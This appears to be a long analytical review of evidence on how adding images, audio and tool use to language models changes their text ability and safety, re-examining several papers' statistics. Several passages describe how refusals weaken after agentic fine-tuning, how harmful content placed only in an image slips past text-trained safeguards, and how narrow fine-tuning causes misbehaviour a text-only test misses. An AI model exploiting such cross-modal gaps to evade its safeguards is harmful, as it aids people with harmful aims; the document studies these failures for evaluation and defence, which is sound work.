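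Controlled training experiments are rare at commercial scale because every comparison model needs its own training run. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares three models: one for text, one for images and video, and an "Omni" model for text, images, video and audio. Each has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for any one token. The team trained the Omni model on the same text and images as the other two, with the same batch sizes and learning-rate schedule. They also adjusted the sampling so that each model went through a given kind of data the same number of times.

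All three are base models, which haven't yet had the final tuning that teaches a model to hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests. Their text scores were:

| Text benchmark | Text-only model | Omni model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.24 | 81.69 | +0.45 |
| MMLU-Redux | 80.17 | 80.60 | +0.43 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.81 | 61.57 | −0.24 |
| SuperGPQA | 38.24 | 40.14 | +1.90 |
| BBH | 83.79 | 83.53 | −0.26 |
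| GSM8K | 90.83 | 91.36 | +0.53 |
| MATH | 60.84 | 60.42 | −0.42 |
| EvalPlus | 69.70 | 73.96 | +4.26 |
| MultiPL-E | 65.75 | 64.79 | −0.96 |
| MBPP | 72.60 | 72.60 | 0 |
| CRUX-O | 66.94 | 69.06 | +2.12 |
| MGSM | 78.75 | 79.93 | +1.18 |
| INCLUDE | 65.17 | 64.73 | −0.44 |

The Omni model scored higher on seven benchmarks, lower on five and equal on one. The average gain was 0.7 points, and half of it came from EvalPlus, a set of about 540 programming problems.

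Xu and colleagues draw inconsistent conclusions from this. In the abstract, they say that the Omni model shows no degradation compared with single-modality models. When they discuss the matched runs, they go further and claim "mutual enhancement", with better performance in every modality. But a few lines later, they say that adding images or audio brought no measurable gain in language ability.

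The last statement fits the text scores best, except on SuperGPQA. That test has about 26,500 questions, so even if we treat the two models' answers as independent, the gain of 1.9 points is about 4.5 standard errors, which luck in the choice of questions would almost never produce. The gain on EvalPlus is larger but only about 1.6 standard errors, because the test is much smaller. None of the other text gains is clearly distinguishable from chance.

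Showing no degradation takes stronger evidence than a lack of significant losses. By the same rough method, the scores rule out, with 95% confidence, losses of more than 0.3 points on MMLU, 1.3 on MMLU-Pro and about 2 on MATH. The team states no non-inferiority margin, so it is unclear whether a possible two-point loss in mathematics would count as degradation.

These calculations also account for only one source of random variation. Retraining the same model with the data in a different random order would change its scores somewhat, but the table reports one run per model without error bars, so it doesn't show by how much. Even the SuperGPQA gain might shrink in a second run. The team writes that repeating the comparison across model sizes would have cost too much.

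On the 12 image and video benchmarks, the Omni model scored higher on nine and lower on three. Its largest gains were 2.5 points on LVBench, which uses long videos, and 2.4 on MMStar, a general image test. It lost 2.4 points on MVBench, another video test, 2.1 on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday photographs, and 0.02 on the third benchmark. So the claim of better performance in every modality is true on average but not for every skill.

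Neither of the two larger losses is well established. MVBench has 4,000 questions, so the loss there has a p-value of about 0.02, which is not significant after correcting for 12 benchmarks. RealWorldQA has only 765, so the true change could be anything from a loss of about 6.5 points to a gain of about 2.4. The gains are also uncertain. The team says that audio consistently improves scores on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures. The Omni model gained 2.1 points there, but with 900 questions, the standard error of that gain is about 2.3 points.

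The text and image comparisons also measure different things. Xu and colleagues write that the runs differed only in the Omni model's extra audio and audio-visual data. That can be true of the comparison with the image model, but the text-only model had no images either, so a change in text scores could come from images, audio or both. Text scores for the image model would have helped to separate the two, but those cells in the table are blank.

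The table has no safety results. A refusal test on base models would have shown little, since they haven't been trained to refuse. To test whether a new modality weakens refusals, the team would have had to give matched models the same final tuning first.

### Equal compute and extra audio

According to the table's caption, the three runs used "exactly matched training compute", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the description. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active weights times the number of tokens. If the models are equal in size and the Omni model is trained on all the same text and images plus audio, its training must use more compute.

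The main training stage of the released Omni model used nearly 2.3 trillion tokens, including 0.57 trillion of text and 0.77 trillion of audio. If the matched runs used a similar mixture, the Omni run needed about four times as much compute as the text-only run.

The team may have matched compute separately for each modality, so that every model used the same amount for text. If so, adding images and audio does little harm to text ability when a developer adds compute for them, though a text-only model with the same total compute might still have scored higher. If the team instead matched total compute, either the Omni model must have read less text than the text-only model, or the text-only model must have reread its text more often. Either would conflict with the statement about equal passes through the data. Equal scores from less text would be a more impressive result. A developer with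 a fixed compute budget needs to know which method the team used.

It is also unclear whether the runs started from an existing text model, so readers can't tell whether the experiment tested modality extension or training on several modalities from the start. Xu and colleagues credit the result to mixing modalities early in text pretraining, but also write that Qwen3-Omni's language model started from the weights of Qwen3, a text model.

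### From base models to released models

The released Omni models did worse on text than the matched base models would suggest. The version tuned for ordinary conversation scored below its text-only counterpart on 10 of 11 text benchmarks, by 3.5 points on average. The version tuned for long reasoning scored lower on 11 of 12, by 3.7 points on average. Xu and colleagues describe the models' text abilities as "on par".

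Some of the losses are too large for that description. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the conversational model scored 76.0%, compared with 90.0% for the text model. On a test of calling software functions, the reasoning model scored 63.2%, compared with 72.4% for its text counterpart. The differences on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest are weaker evidence because the contest has only 30 problems. The conversational Omni model scored 3.7 points higher than its counterpart, while the reasoning one scored 11.3 points lower.

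The Omni model may have lost the text ability during final tuning, which had to cover speech and images as well as text. MMLU-Redux, which appears in both comparisons, supports this explanation. The Omni model was 0.4 points ahead as a base model and 2.7 points behind after tuning for conversation. But the team didn't report matched tuning runs, and the text-only models had their own final tuning. The base-model table also has no tests of instruction following or function calling, so losses in those skills could have begun earlier.

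The successor's report, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, repeats the claim of no degradation but supports it only with results from released models. It includes the small text losses described earlier and a larger set of image and video results. The Omni model scored higher than Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct on 8 of 24 still-image benchmarks, lower on 15 and equal on one. It scored higher on all six video benchmarks.

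These results differ from the pattern in the matched runs. RealWorldQA and MVBench, the two benchmarks with clear losses in 2025, rose by 5.0 and 2.3 points, so adding audio probably doesn't consistently lower scores on them. MMMU, which the team had said audio consistently improves, fell by 0.9 points. Only the gain on long videos looks similar in both reports, at 2.5 points on LVBench in the first and 2.6 in the second. Audio could plausibly help with video, where sound and pictures occur together, but the released models may also differ in other ways.

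### Limiting the loss of text ability

Smaller experiments can test whether a change in the training recipe prevents forgetting. An early attempt, the 2024 study by Srivastava and colleagues, found that five of nine models got worse at text tasks, mainly at producing text. Averaged over the nine models, scores on four tests of understanding hardly changed, but accuracy fell by 5.3 points on a test of supplying the last word of a passage. Models already trained to follow instructions forgot less. The ordinary version of Pythia with 1.4 billion weights lost 8.1 points on the last-word test, while its instruction-trained version gained 1.0.

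They then compared remedies on the smallest Pythia model, which has 160 million weights. One remedy, LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, with far fewer adjustable numbers. Another, called soft targets, trains the model to give the correct next token a probability of 1 − α instead of the usual 1, with the remaining α shared equally among all the other tokens. Training therefore stops raising the correct token's probability sooner, which should change the weights less.

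Ordinary image training lowered the model's average text score from 32.6 to 24.8. The score ended at 29.8 with soft targets and 30.9 with LoRA. The paper credits soft targets with the least forgetting, but its own table shows less with LoRA. Soft targets did have a clear advantage on images. They doubled the image score from 5.3 to 10.6 as measured by the paper's harmonic mean, an average that the weakest test dominates. An ordinary average of the same four image tests rises less, from 14.7 to 17.8, while LoRA lowers it to 12.4.

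Soft targets lost their advantage when the researchers taught a 410-million-weight Pythia the image tasks one after another instead of all together. After the stage on general questions about images, the model trained with soft targets was 14.7 points below its starting level on text, compared with 12.2 for ordinary training, and its image score was only 0.2. The best method combined LoRA and soft targets with a 1% sample of the earlier image tasks, and it left the model 2.8 points below its starting level on text at the end of training. A developer can't assume that a remedy will still work when the training schedule changes.

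Other remedies leave the training alone and repair the model afterwards. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Locate-then-Merge*, start with the difference between the weights before and after image training:

Δ = θ_tuned − θ_base

The simplest repair, called task arithmetic, applies only part of that change:

θ_merged = θ_base + αΔ

With α = 0 this gives the original text model, and with α = 1 the fully trained one. Yu and Ananiadou propose a more selective version, Neuron-Fusion. They noticed that image training changes a few neurons much more than the rest, and they suspected that those neurons hold the new visual skill while many small changes elsewhere damage language. Their method works in three steps:

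1. Add up the absolute changes in each neuron's weights, and mark the neurons with the largest totals.
2. Shrink or discard much of the change across the whole model.
3. Restore the marked neurons' changes.

The table shows average scores on seven text tests and six image tests for Llama 3 and Mistral. The Neuron-Fusion scores are for the variant that builds on task arithmetic.

| Model | Version | Text | Images |
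|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Original language model | 62.9 | 48.6 |
| | After image training | 57.1 | 64.8 |
| | Task arithmetic | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| | Neuron-Fusion | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | Original language model | 56.9 | 32.5 |
| | After image training | 55.4 | 63.1 |
| | Task arithmetic | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| | Neuron-Fusion | 57.8 | 62.7 |

The researchers obtained the image scores in the "original" rows by putting the unchanged language model back into the trained image system. This restores all the text ability but loses much of the vision ability. Task arithmetic does far better than using either the original or the fully trained language model. In Llama 3, it reduces the text loss from 5.8 points to 1.5 and lowers the image score by 0.9 points. In Mistral, it removes the text loss with no visible drop in the image score.

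Neuron-Fusion raises the text score by half a point in Llama 3 and by nearly a point in Mistral, where it lowers the image score by 0.4 points. Yu and Ananiadou's claim that it consistently has the best overall score is true only of its best variants, and some of the others scored below plain task arithmetic. With this many similar methods compared, chance alone could put one a few tenths of a point ahead. Moving the weights part of the way back recovers most of the lost text ability, and this effect is large and repeated.

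Some of the lost vision also came from how the model replied. With the original language model in place, Llama scored zero on an image-based science test. It sometimes declined to answer, saying for example that it couldn't see the image directly. The full method raised the score to 52.6%.

The text tests in both studies cover skills such as reading, common sense and science. Neither study's main results include refusal of harmful requests, so a developer can't tell from the repaired scores whether a remedy also restores safety behaviour.

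### Training a model to act on websites

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on safety for tool use. The researchers trained three open models on harmless examples of web browsing and gave each model two tests before and after the training. The first had 165 ordinary tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. The second, WebDojo, had 63 harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods or posting offensive messages on simulated sites.

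Llama 3.1 8B went from completing 2.4% of the ordinary tasks to 22.4%, and from 23.8% of the harmful tasks to 61.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the 38-point rise on harmful tasks is about 22 to 54 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, even on such a small test.

Converting the published percentages back into counts shows more about how the behaviour changed. "Neither" means the model neither refused nor finished the task.

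| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Neither | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before | 2.4% | 20 | 28 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, after | 22.4% | 5 | 19 | 39 |
| GLM-4, before | 5.5% | 2 | 44 | 17 |
| GLM-4, after | 17.0% | 3 | 26 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5, before | 3.0% | 2 | 52 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5, after | 7.3% | 8 | 19 | 36 |

Hahm and colleagues write that the training lowered refusals, but on this test refusals fell only in Llama. They rose by one task in GLM-4 and by six in Qwen2.5, which is too little to show that training made either model more cautious. But because refusals didn't fall in these two models, a loss of refusals can't explain why both completed many more harmful tasks.

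The more likely explanation is that training made the models better at using websites. Before training, they could barely operate one, so many of their harmful attempts failed. Qwen2.5 became much better at both harmless and harmful web tasks. Of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 9 of 61 before training and 36 of 55 afterwards.

In Llama, both things changed. It refused 15 fewer tasks, and its success on those it didn't refuse rose from 35% to 67%. We can estimate the contribution of each change by letting only one of them happen:

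- If refusals had fallen but competence had stayed the same, Llama would have completed about 20 harmful tasks, or 5 more than before.
- If competence had risen but refusals had stayed the same, it would have completed about 29, or 14 more.

The actual increase was 24 tasks. Depending on which change is counted first, fewer refusals account for 5 to 10 of them and greater competence for 14 to 19. This split assumes that the tasks Llama stopped refusing were about as difficult as the others.

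The researchers saw the same two changes in a second experiment, in which they trained the models to act by writing code and gave them 2,085 harmful coding tasks. Llama's completion of these tasks rose from 43.4% to 66.1%, and its refusals fell from 15.2% to 2.6%. Its success on harmless tasks stayed at 71.8%, but this doesn't rule out greater competence as a cause. The harmless tasks were text-based household chores, such as putting a cooled pan on a counter, and a model can get better at running system commands without getting better at those.

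The exact size of the effect is uncertain. In another table in the paper, the trained Llama web agent has a harmful completion rate of 76.2% and no refusals, compared with 61.9% and 7.9% in the main results. The web prompt also instructs the model to try its best not to reject the user's demand. Both versions of each model received that instruction, so the comparison is fair, but refusal rates might be higher under a neutral prompt.

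The trained model gives more help to someone with bad intentions whatever the cause, but the cause affects how a developer can fix the problem. The developer can try to restore lost refusals, but can't remove the new competence without undoing the purpose of the training. Qwen2.5 rarely refused harmful web tasks even before the training, so the developer of a model like it would have to teach new refusals rather than restore old ones.

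In Llama, the training seems to have suppressed refusals without erasing them. Before training, all of its refusals on the web test began with "I cannot". When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained model to begin every reply with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then had another language model search for a better opening sentence. With the best sentence it found, Llama refused 79% of harmful tasks and completed 10%. This approach lowered success on ordinary tasks by at most five points across the three open models.

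### Measuring willingness and competence separately

A completion rate for harmful tasks mixes a model's willingness with its skill. AgentHarm, a test of models with tools, separates them by pairing 176 harmful tasks with 176 similar harmless ones and counting refusals on their own. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, used it to compare several ways of changing a model's behaviour. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, the results in percent were:

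| Change to the model | Harmful score | Harmful requests refused | Harmful score when not refusing | Harmless score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 21.6 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| Prompt: reason before each action | 47.8 | 25.6 | 60.4 | 69.3 |
| Prompt: refuse harmful requests | 29.3 | 44.3 | 52.4 | 53.8 |
| Safety training for tool use | 6.7 | 85.8 | 47.3 | 64.2 |

In the second row, telling the model to reason before each action made it refuse slightly more often, yet its harmful score rose by nearly six points because it had become better at all kinds of tasks. An evaluator who looked only at that score would wrongly conclude that the model had become less safe in its choices. In the third row, by contrast, an instruction to refuse harmful requests doubled refusals without changing competence.

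The safety training in the last row changed the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues wrote harmful and harmless requests from the same sequences of actions, such as a web search followed by an email, and trained the model to refuse the harmful requests and carry out the harmless ones. Performance on harmless tasks improved by 10.8 points, but the model also began to refuse 5.7% of harmless requests. When they left the harmless requests out of training, performance on harmless tasks fell to about 35%.

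They also tried leaving the harmful requests out of the training data, which made it resemble the harmless examples in the web experiment. Qwen2.5's harmful score then returned to roughly its original level. In the web experiment, training on harmless examples had quadrupled the same model's completion of harmful tasks. Qwen2.5 could already do many of the AgentHarm tasks but had almost no skill with websites, so web training had much more room to improve it. This probably explains the difference, but the experiments also used different data and tests, which may have contributed.

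In the web experiment, WebDojo includes harmless tasks that resemble the harmful ones. On a subset of 49 of each kind, the trained Llama completed 73.5% of the harmless tasks and 63.3% of the harmful ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The published results don't include the original model's score on those harmless tasks, which could have shown why harm rose in this experiment's models. If that score was low, most of the rise came from competence, but if it was already high, the training must have weakened the model's caution.

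### Connecting tools without further training

Connecting tools to a model without changing its weights causes no forgetting, but it may still change the model's behavior. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash refused close to 90% or more of harmful requests for information. When the models had tools and the harmful requests called for action, GPT-4o-mini refused 18% and Gemini refused 9%.

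The two tests used different requests, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Requests for action may be harder to recognise as harmful, whether or not a tool is present. Two 2026 experiments described earlier come closer to isolating the tool's effect. Paturi and colleagues measured its effect on accuracy, and Yu, Carroll and Bentley measured its effect on rule-breaking. Because their tasks and prompts differ, their results can't show whether a tool that lowers accuracy also weakens safety in the same model. To find out, an evaluator would need to give one model matched harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the tool.

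An instruction in the prompt is the easiest safeguard to add to a model with unchanged weights, but it works only if the model already has some tendency to refuse. The instruction that doubled Qwen2.5's refusals raised the refusal rate of Ministral, another small open model, only from 0.0% to 0.6%. After the safety training raised that rate to 79.5%, the same instruction raised it to 88.6%, but Ministral then also refused 18.2% of harmless requests.

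## The same task given by text, image and voice

An evaluator can also keep the model fixed and give it the same question as text, as speech, or partly as an image. This comparison shows whether an ability or a safeguard carries over to the new modality, but not whether the model got worse in the old one.

Suppose a text model scores 80% on typed mathematics questions, and its developer trains it to understand speech. If the new version scores 80% on typed questions and 60% on spoken ones, the update hasn't hurt its typed performance, but the skill carries over poorly to speech. If it scores 65% on both, the skill carries over fully, but typed performance has dropped by 15 points. Comparing only the new version's typed and spoken scores would make the first update look worse, even though only the second lowered the typed score.

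Many studies compare the original text model, given text, with the new model, given speech. That gap adds two losses together:

original by text − new by voice = (original by text − new by text) + (new by text − new by voice)

The first bracketed term measures how much the model's performance on text got worse, and the second measures how much of its ability on text fails to carry over to the new modality. To separate them, the evaluator also has to test the new version with typed questions.

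### Reasoning by voice

*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VERA, a benchmark that measures how well voice systems reason. It started with about 22,000 questions from five text benchmarks. A language model removed questions that needed a diagram or required a listener to remember too much. Another rewrote the rest for speech, for example turning "2024" into "twenty twenty-four", and a third checked that the rewriting had preserved the reasoning. A speech synthesiser then read out the 2,931 questions that remained. In a manual check of 200, the meaning and logic were intact. The text models received the same questions in writing.

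The table gives accuracy in percent. The researchers built LiveAnswer, in which GPT-5 does the reasoning and a faster model, Llama 3.3, turns it into speech.

| Questions | GPT-5, text | GPT-4o, text | LiveAnswer, voice | GPT-realtime, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (115) | 74.8 | 10.4 | 59.1 | 6.1 |
| Web research (1,107) | 12.3 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Graduate science (161) | 42.2 | 21.7 | 31.7 | 13.0 |
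| Long documents (548) | 80.8 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 9.3 |
| Short facts (1,000) | 48.3 | 37.5 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| Average | 51.7 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 11.3 |

GPT-5 solved 86 of the 115 mathematics problems in writing, and GPT-realtime solved 7 by voice. The average gap is 40.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 37.7 to 43.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The channel may not explain most of the 40-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime either, because they are different models. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, while GPT-realtime has to start talking within seconds. GPT-4o, an older text model from the same company that doesn't reason in this way, averaged only 5.2 points more than GPT-realtime, so about 35 of the 40 points separate two text models. The results on long-document questions also suggest that the channel isn't the main cause. These questions have the largest gap,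 71.5 points, even though the document came as text and only a question of about four seconds was spoken.

Typing questions to the voice models would have been the best test of the effect of voice, because the same speed-optimized models would have handled both speech and text. Lin and colleagues chose not to do this, reasoning that voice models stay built for speed whatever the input. They acknowledge that their study can't isolate the effect of voice, but it does show how much accuracy a customer gives up by talking to a voice assistant instead of typing to the best text model.

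They also tested three ordinary explanations for the gap and concluded that none was sufficient. The evidence is uneven:

- **Too little time to think.** Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model, has a thinking mode that delayed its first response from 2.4 seconds to 15.1. Its average accuracy went from 1.7% to 1.5%. But it solved none of the mathematics problems in either mode, so this doesn't show whether a stronger model would benefit from more time.
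- **Unclear speech.** Transcripts of the voice models' answers had error rates between 7.9% and 19.8%, and even the clearest speakers reasoned badly. This makes garbled output an unlikely main cause. It doesn't rule out mishearing, because the researchers measured how clearly the models spoke and not how well they understood the question.
- **Reasoning and talking at the same time.** LiveAnswer separates the two and still scored 15.7 points below GPT-5 on mathematics, which Lin and colleagues attribute largely to the narrating model. But it also recovered 53 of the 69 points that GPT-realtime had lost. Most of the mathematics gap disappears when a strong reasoner works behind the voice, though users wait about ten seconds for the first sound.

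A later benchmark, *τ-Voice* (2026), supports this reading. GPT-5 completed 85% of the benchmark's agent tasks by text, and GPT-4.1, the best text model without extended reasoning, completed 54%. The best voice system nearly matched GPT-4.1, completing 51% with clean audio. With background noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking, the best voice score was 38%. This further loss does come from the channel, and VERA would have missed much of it because it used clean synthetic speech.

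VERA's percentages are for 2025 systems. *μ-Bench* (2026) lists GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.8 Live among current voice models, and *DuplexWorld* (2026) describes today's voice agents as far more capable than those in earlier benchmarks.

### When the model has to speak its answer

Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran a much cleaner comparison in *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models*. They gave one model the same spoken questions twice and changed only the form of the answer. The model wrote its answer in one condition, and wrote and spoke at once in the other. They scored the written text in both.

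Step-Audio-2-mini correctly answered 75.3% of the questions in Spoken-MQA, a set of spoken mathematics problems, when it only had to write. When it also had to speak, the accuracy of its written answers fell by 42.9 points to 32.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the loss was 29.7 points. Baichuan-Audio lost 12.4 points on Spoken-MQA and 10.4 on GSM8K.

Both models alternate between a few pieces of text and a few pieces of sound. Each new word therefore depends partly on the sounds before it, which seems to disrupt the reasoning. On 1,000 questions recorded by people, asking Step-Audio to reason step by step widened the gap from 8.2 points to 19.0.

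The remedy trains the model to match a frozen copy of itself. The model answers in the combined mode, and at each word the frozen copy computes probabilities for the next word from the same question and only the text written so far. Training moves the combined mode's probabilities towards the copy's, while a second loss term keeps the sound predictions close to the original model's. The gap fell to 16.3 points on Spoken-MQA and 13.0 on GSM8K, and accuracy in the writing-only mode hardly changed.

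What the user hears improved much less:

| Step-Audio-2-mini | Spoken-MQA, written | Spoken-MQA, spoken | GSM8K, written | GSM8K, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.5 | 28.7 | 39.5 | 36.2 |
| After the remedy | 58.9 | 36.2 | 56.9 | 35.3 |
| Variant without the limit to text words | 60.7 | 11.2 | 55.8 | 13.0 |

On GSM8K, the written score rose by 17 points while the spoken score didn't improve. The variant in the last row has the best written score on Spoken-MQA, so a developer who chose by that score would release a model whose spoken answers are right only 11% of the time. Tan and colleagues scored the spoken answers using speech recognition, which may have made mistakes. But the original model's spoken score was only 3.8 points below its written score, so ordinary transcription errors can't explain a difference of 23 or 50 points.

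### Gaps that have narrowed

In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the gap between voice and text performance small by making speech input more like text. Their encoder gives the language model a transcript and a compact summary of how the speaker sounded. Averaged over six benchmarks, their larger model scored 0.7 points below the original text model. The gap was 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-Omni, an earlier model built on the same text model. On mathematics, the gap was 5.0 points for their model and 19.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni. These gaps compare each new model given spoken input with the original model given text, so they include any forgetting.

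An average gap can be small even when the gaps on individual tasks are large. Kimi-Audio has an average gap of only 3.5 points in the same table, but it was 22.6 points worse than its text model at choosing the ending of a story and 14.8 points better on questions about everyday physical tasks.

A single task can account for most of the gap between a model's text and voice scores. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), Phi-4 and Qwen performed at chance on spoken puzzles about who is lying, although one of them solved 91.6% of the written versions. When those puzzles were excluded, Phi-4's average gap shrank from 13.1 points to 3.9, and Qwen did 1.9 points better by voice than by text. Prompting the models to list the people in the puzzle first raised their scores on that task by 16 to 24 points without further training.

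Newer commercial models have nearly closed the gap between audio and text on some tasks. On one reasoning task in *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.477 from audio and 0.561 from an accurate transcript. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.588 from audio and 0.589 from the transcript.

*IHBench* (2026), which tests how voice agents recover from interruptions, uses an equivalence test. Across six configurations of Gemini, task-completion scores were 0.7 points lower with audio than with transcripts, and the test ruled out a difference larger than two points in either direction. This is evidence of no meaningful difference for Gemini, at least on these tasks. Nine open-weight configurations scored about eight points lower with audio and failed the equivalence test even with a five-point margin.

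### Whether refusals carry over

A model that learned to refuse from text examples alone may fail to refuse when a request includes an image. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) measured this in models from 2023. The text model Vicuna gave unsafe answers to 26.1% of 750 harmful requests. LLaVA, which was built from Vicuna, did so for 68.3% when each request came with a related photograph. The paper doesn't report LLaVA's answers without the photographs, so LLaVA's training may have weakened refusals in general. A change to the early image training, which brought the model's internal representations of images and text closer together, lowered the rate with photographs to 52.0%.

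The problem persists in newer models. In a pilot test, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that a model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text revealed the danger, but 53.3% when only the image did. On another benchmark, HoliSafe, Qwen3-VL-8B gave unsafe responses to 33% of requests with harmful text and a harmless image, and to 92% with harmless text and a harmful image. The rates differ greatly between the two tests, but safeguards worked better on text than on images in both.

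Xiao and colleagues then adjusted the model's internal activations, using the pattern that harmful text produces. On SIUO, a test in which the text and image are harmless separately but dangerous together, Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe responses fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. Responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't simply refusing more.

A text-only safety test can also miss damage from later training. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on pictures of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions, and another model rated the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 100. With their standard training setting, the average was 41.2 on text questions and 70.7 on questions with images. With the setting that adjusted the fewest parameters,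 the average was 39.1 on questions with images but only 1.2 on text questions, so the model would have passed a text-only test.

The two tests contained different questions, 150 in text and 250 with images, so part of the difference may come from the questions. The paper also gives the same figure, 39.12, with the same margin of error, for a separate experiment with less harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying error. The researchers deliberately chose harmful training data, unlike the harmless web examples that made Hahm and colleagues' agents complete more harmful tasks. The study shows that a text test can miss damage, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary image training causes it.

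There is less evidence about sound. In *MCBench*, Luong, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave models scenes made of an image, a sound clip and a written remark, and asked whether each scene was safe. Replacing only the sound with a written description modestly improved the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash and one Qwen model but worsened those of two smaller models. The test measures whether a model recognises danger, which it needs to do before it can refuse, but not whether it refuses.

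### More channels, more outcomes

Pooling results across channels can hide a failure in one of them. If nine-tenths of a safety test were text, a model that was safe 98.3% of the time on text and 53.3% on images would score 94% overall. Each channel therefore needs its own result. Testing ten abilities with typed, pictured or spoken questions and written or spoken answers gives 60 results. For safety, the evaluator also has to vary whether the danger comes from the text, the image, or only the combination of the two.

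If nothing had changed and the 60 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level would be 95%. Requiring every outcome to pass a non-inferiority test avoids the need to correct for multiple comparisons but takes more data. For the same margin and flip rate, giving a harmless update an 80% chance of passing all 60 tests takes about 40% more questions per test than it would with ten tests, or more than eight times as many questions in total. Outcomes in different channels are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but few developers would have the resources to test every combination equally well.

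### Making the tasks match

A gap in scores between two channels is informative only if both carry the same task. With speech, the model may mishear the question and answer a different one. An evaluator can estimate this effect by adding a third condition, in which the model reads a transcript made by speech recognition software. In the MSEB results, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.561 from accurate transcripts, 0.549 from automatic ones and 0.477 from the audio, so errors like the software's would explain only about a seventh of the gap between accurate transcripts and audio. In Cui and colleagues' tests, pipelines that transcribed the question and passed it to an unchanged text model lost 3.0 to 4.3 points on average.

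Errors lower scores more when exact words matter. In *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a set of Persian tasks, Qwen3-Omni's score was only 0.03 lower with audio input when it translated from English, but 0.33 lower when it had to identify what a speaker wanted.

A recording can also contain information that its transcript lacks. On questions where tone or other sounds help, *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text, though the answer format accounts for part of the difference. Evaluators testing whether reasoning carries over should leave such questions out.

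Time limits create a different mismatch. A voice assistant that pauses for 30 seconds is hardly usable, while a person typing may accept the wait. VERA gave each channel its normal time, which shows what users will get, but giving both the same time comes closer to isolating the effect of the channel. Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison. In *Is Text All You Need?* (2026), 20.9% of one speech model's outputs contained no readable answer, often because the limit cut off an explanation, compared with 0.8% for a version trained on more tasks. The two models scored 28.6% and 43.5% overall, but 36.1% and 43.9% when counting only readable answers, so about half of the apparent difference in reasoning came from outputs with no readable answer.

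If a model can't read an image, it will score lower on an ability test but may score higher on a safety test, because it can't carry out a harmful request that it can't make out. Evaluators therefore need to check separately what the model saw. Xiao and colleagues examined 200 unsafe responses. In 37% of them, the model had overlooked the risky part of the input, a failure that better vision might fix. In the other 63%, it had responded to that part without recognising the danger, and better vision probably wouldn't help.

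Replacing a picture with text changes more than the modality, because whoever writes the text decides what matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 70.7% of the unsafe scenes in MCBench when given the original scenes, and 99.8% when Luong and colleagues gave it the deciding facts in writing instead. But its accuracy on safe scenes fell by 16.8 points, to about 41%, so it was calling most of those unsafe too. A plain description of everything in the picture would have made a fairer comparison than a list of the facts that decide the answer.

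## What developers tested and missed at release

When developers release a commercial model, they often publish a system card that describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. Outsiders can't retrain these models, so system cards are often the best public evidence of how an update changed them. But the company selling the model produces this evidence, and usually publishes only totals rather than the result for each question.

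The table compares five OpenAI releases. Two added a new kind of input, one changed the model inside an agent that operates a web browser, and two were general updates.

| Release | What it added | Earlier version used for comparison | Uncertainty or prior plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, September 2023 | Image input | An early version of itself | Internal target of 100% refusals on one test |
| GPT-4o voice, August 2024 | Speech input and output | The GPT-4o then in use | Preregistered thresholds for persuasion |
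| o3 Operator, 2025 | New model for a browsing agent | The older Operator, and o3 itself | None given with the refusal scores |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | General update | GPT-5.3 Instant | Paired significance test, no margin |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | General upgrade | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% intervals on some tests |

### Images and voice

GPT-4V let users include images in prompts for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a model trained on text and images by the same process as GPT-4, so there was no obvious text-only original to compare it with. The main question about side effects was whether GPT-4's refusals would still work when part of a request was an image.

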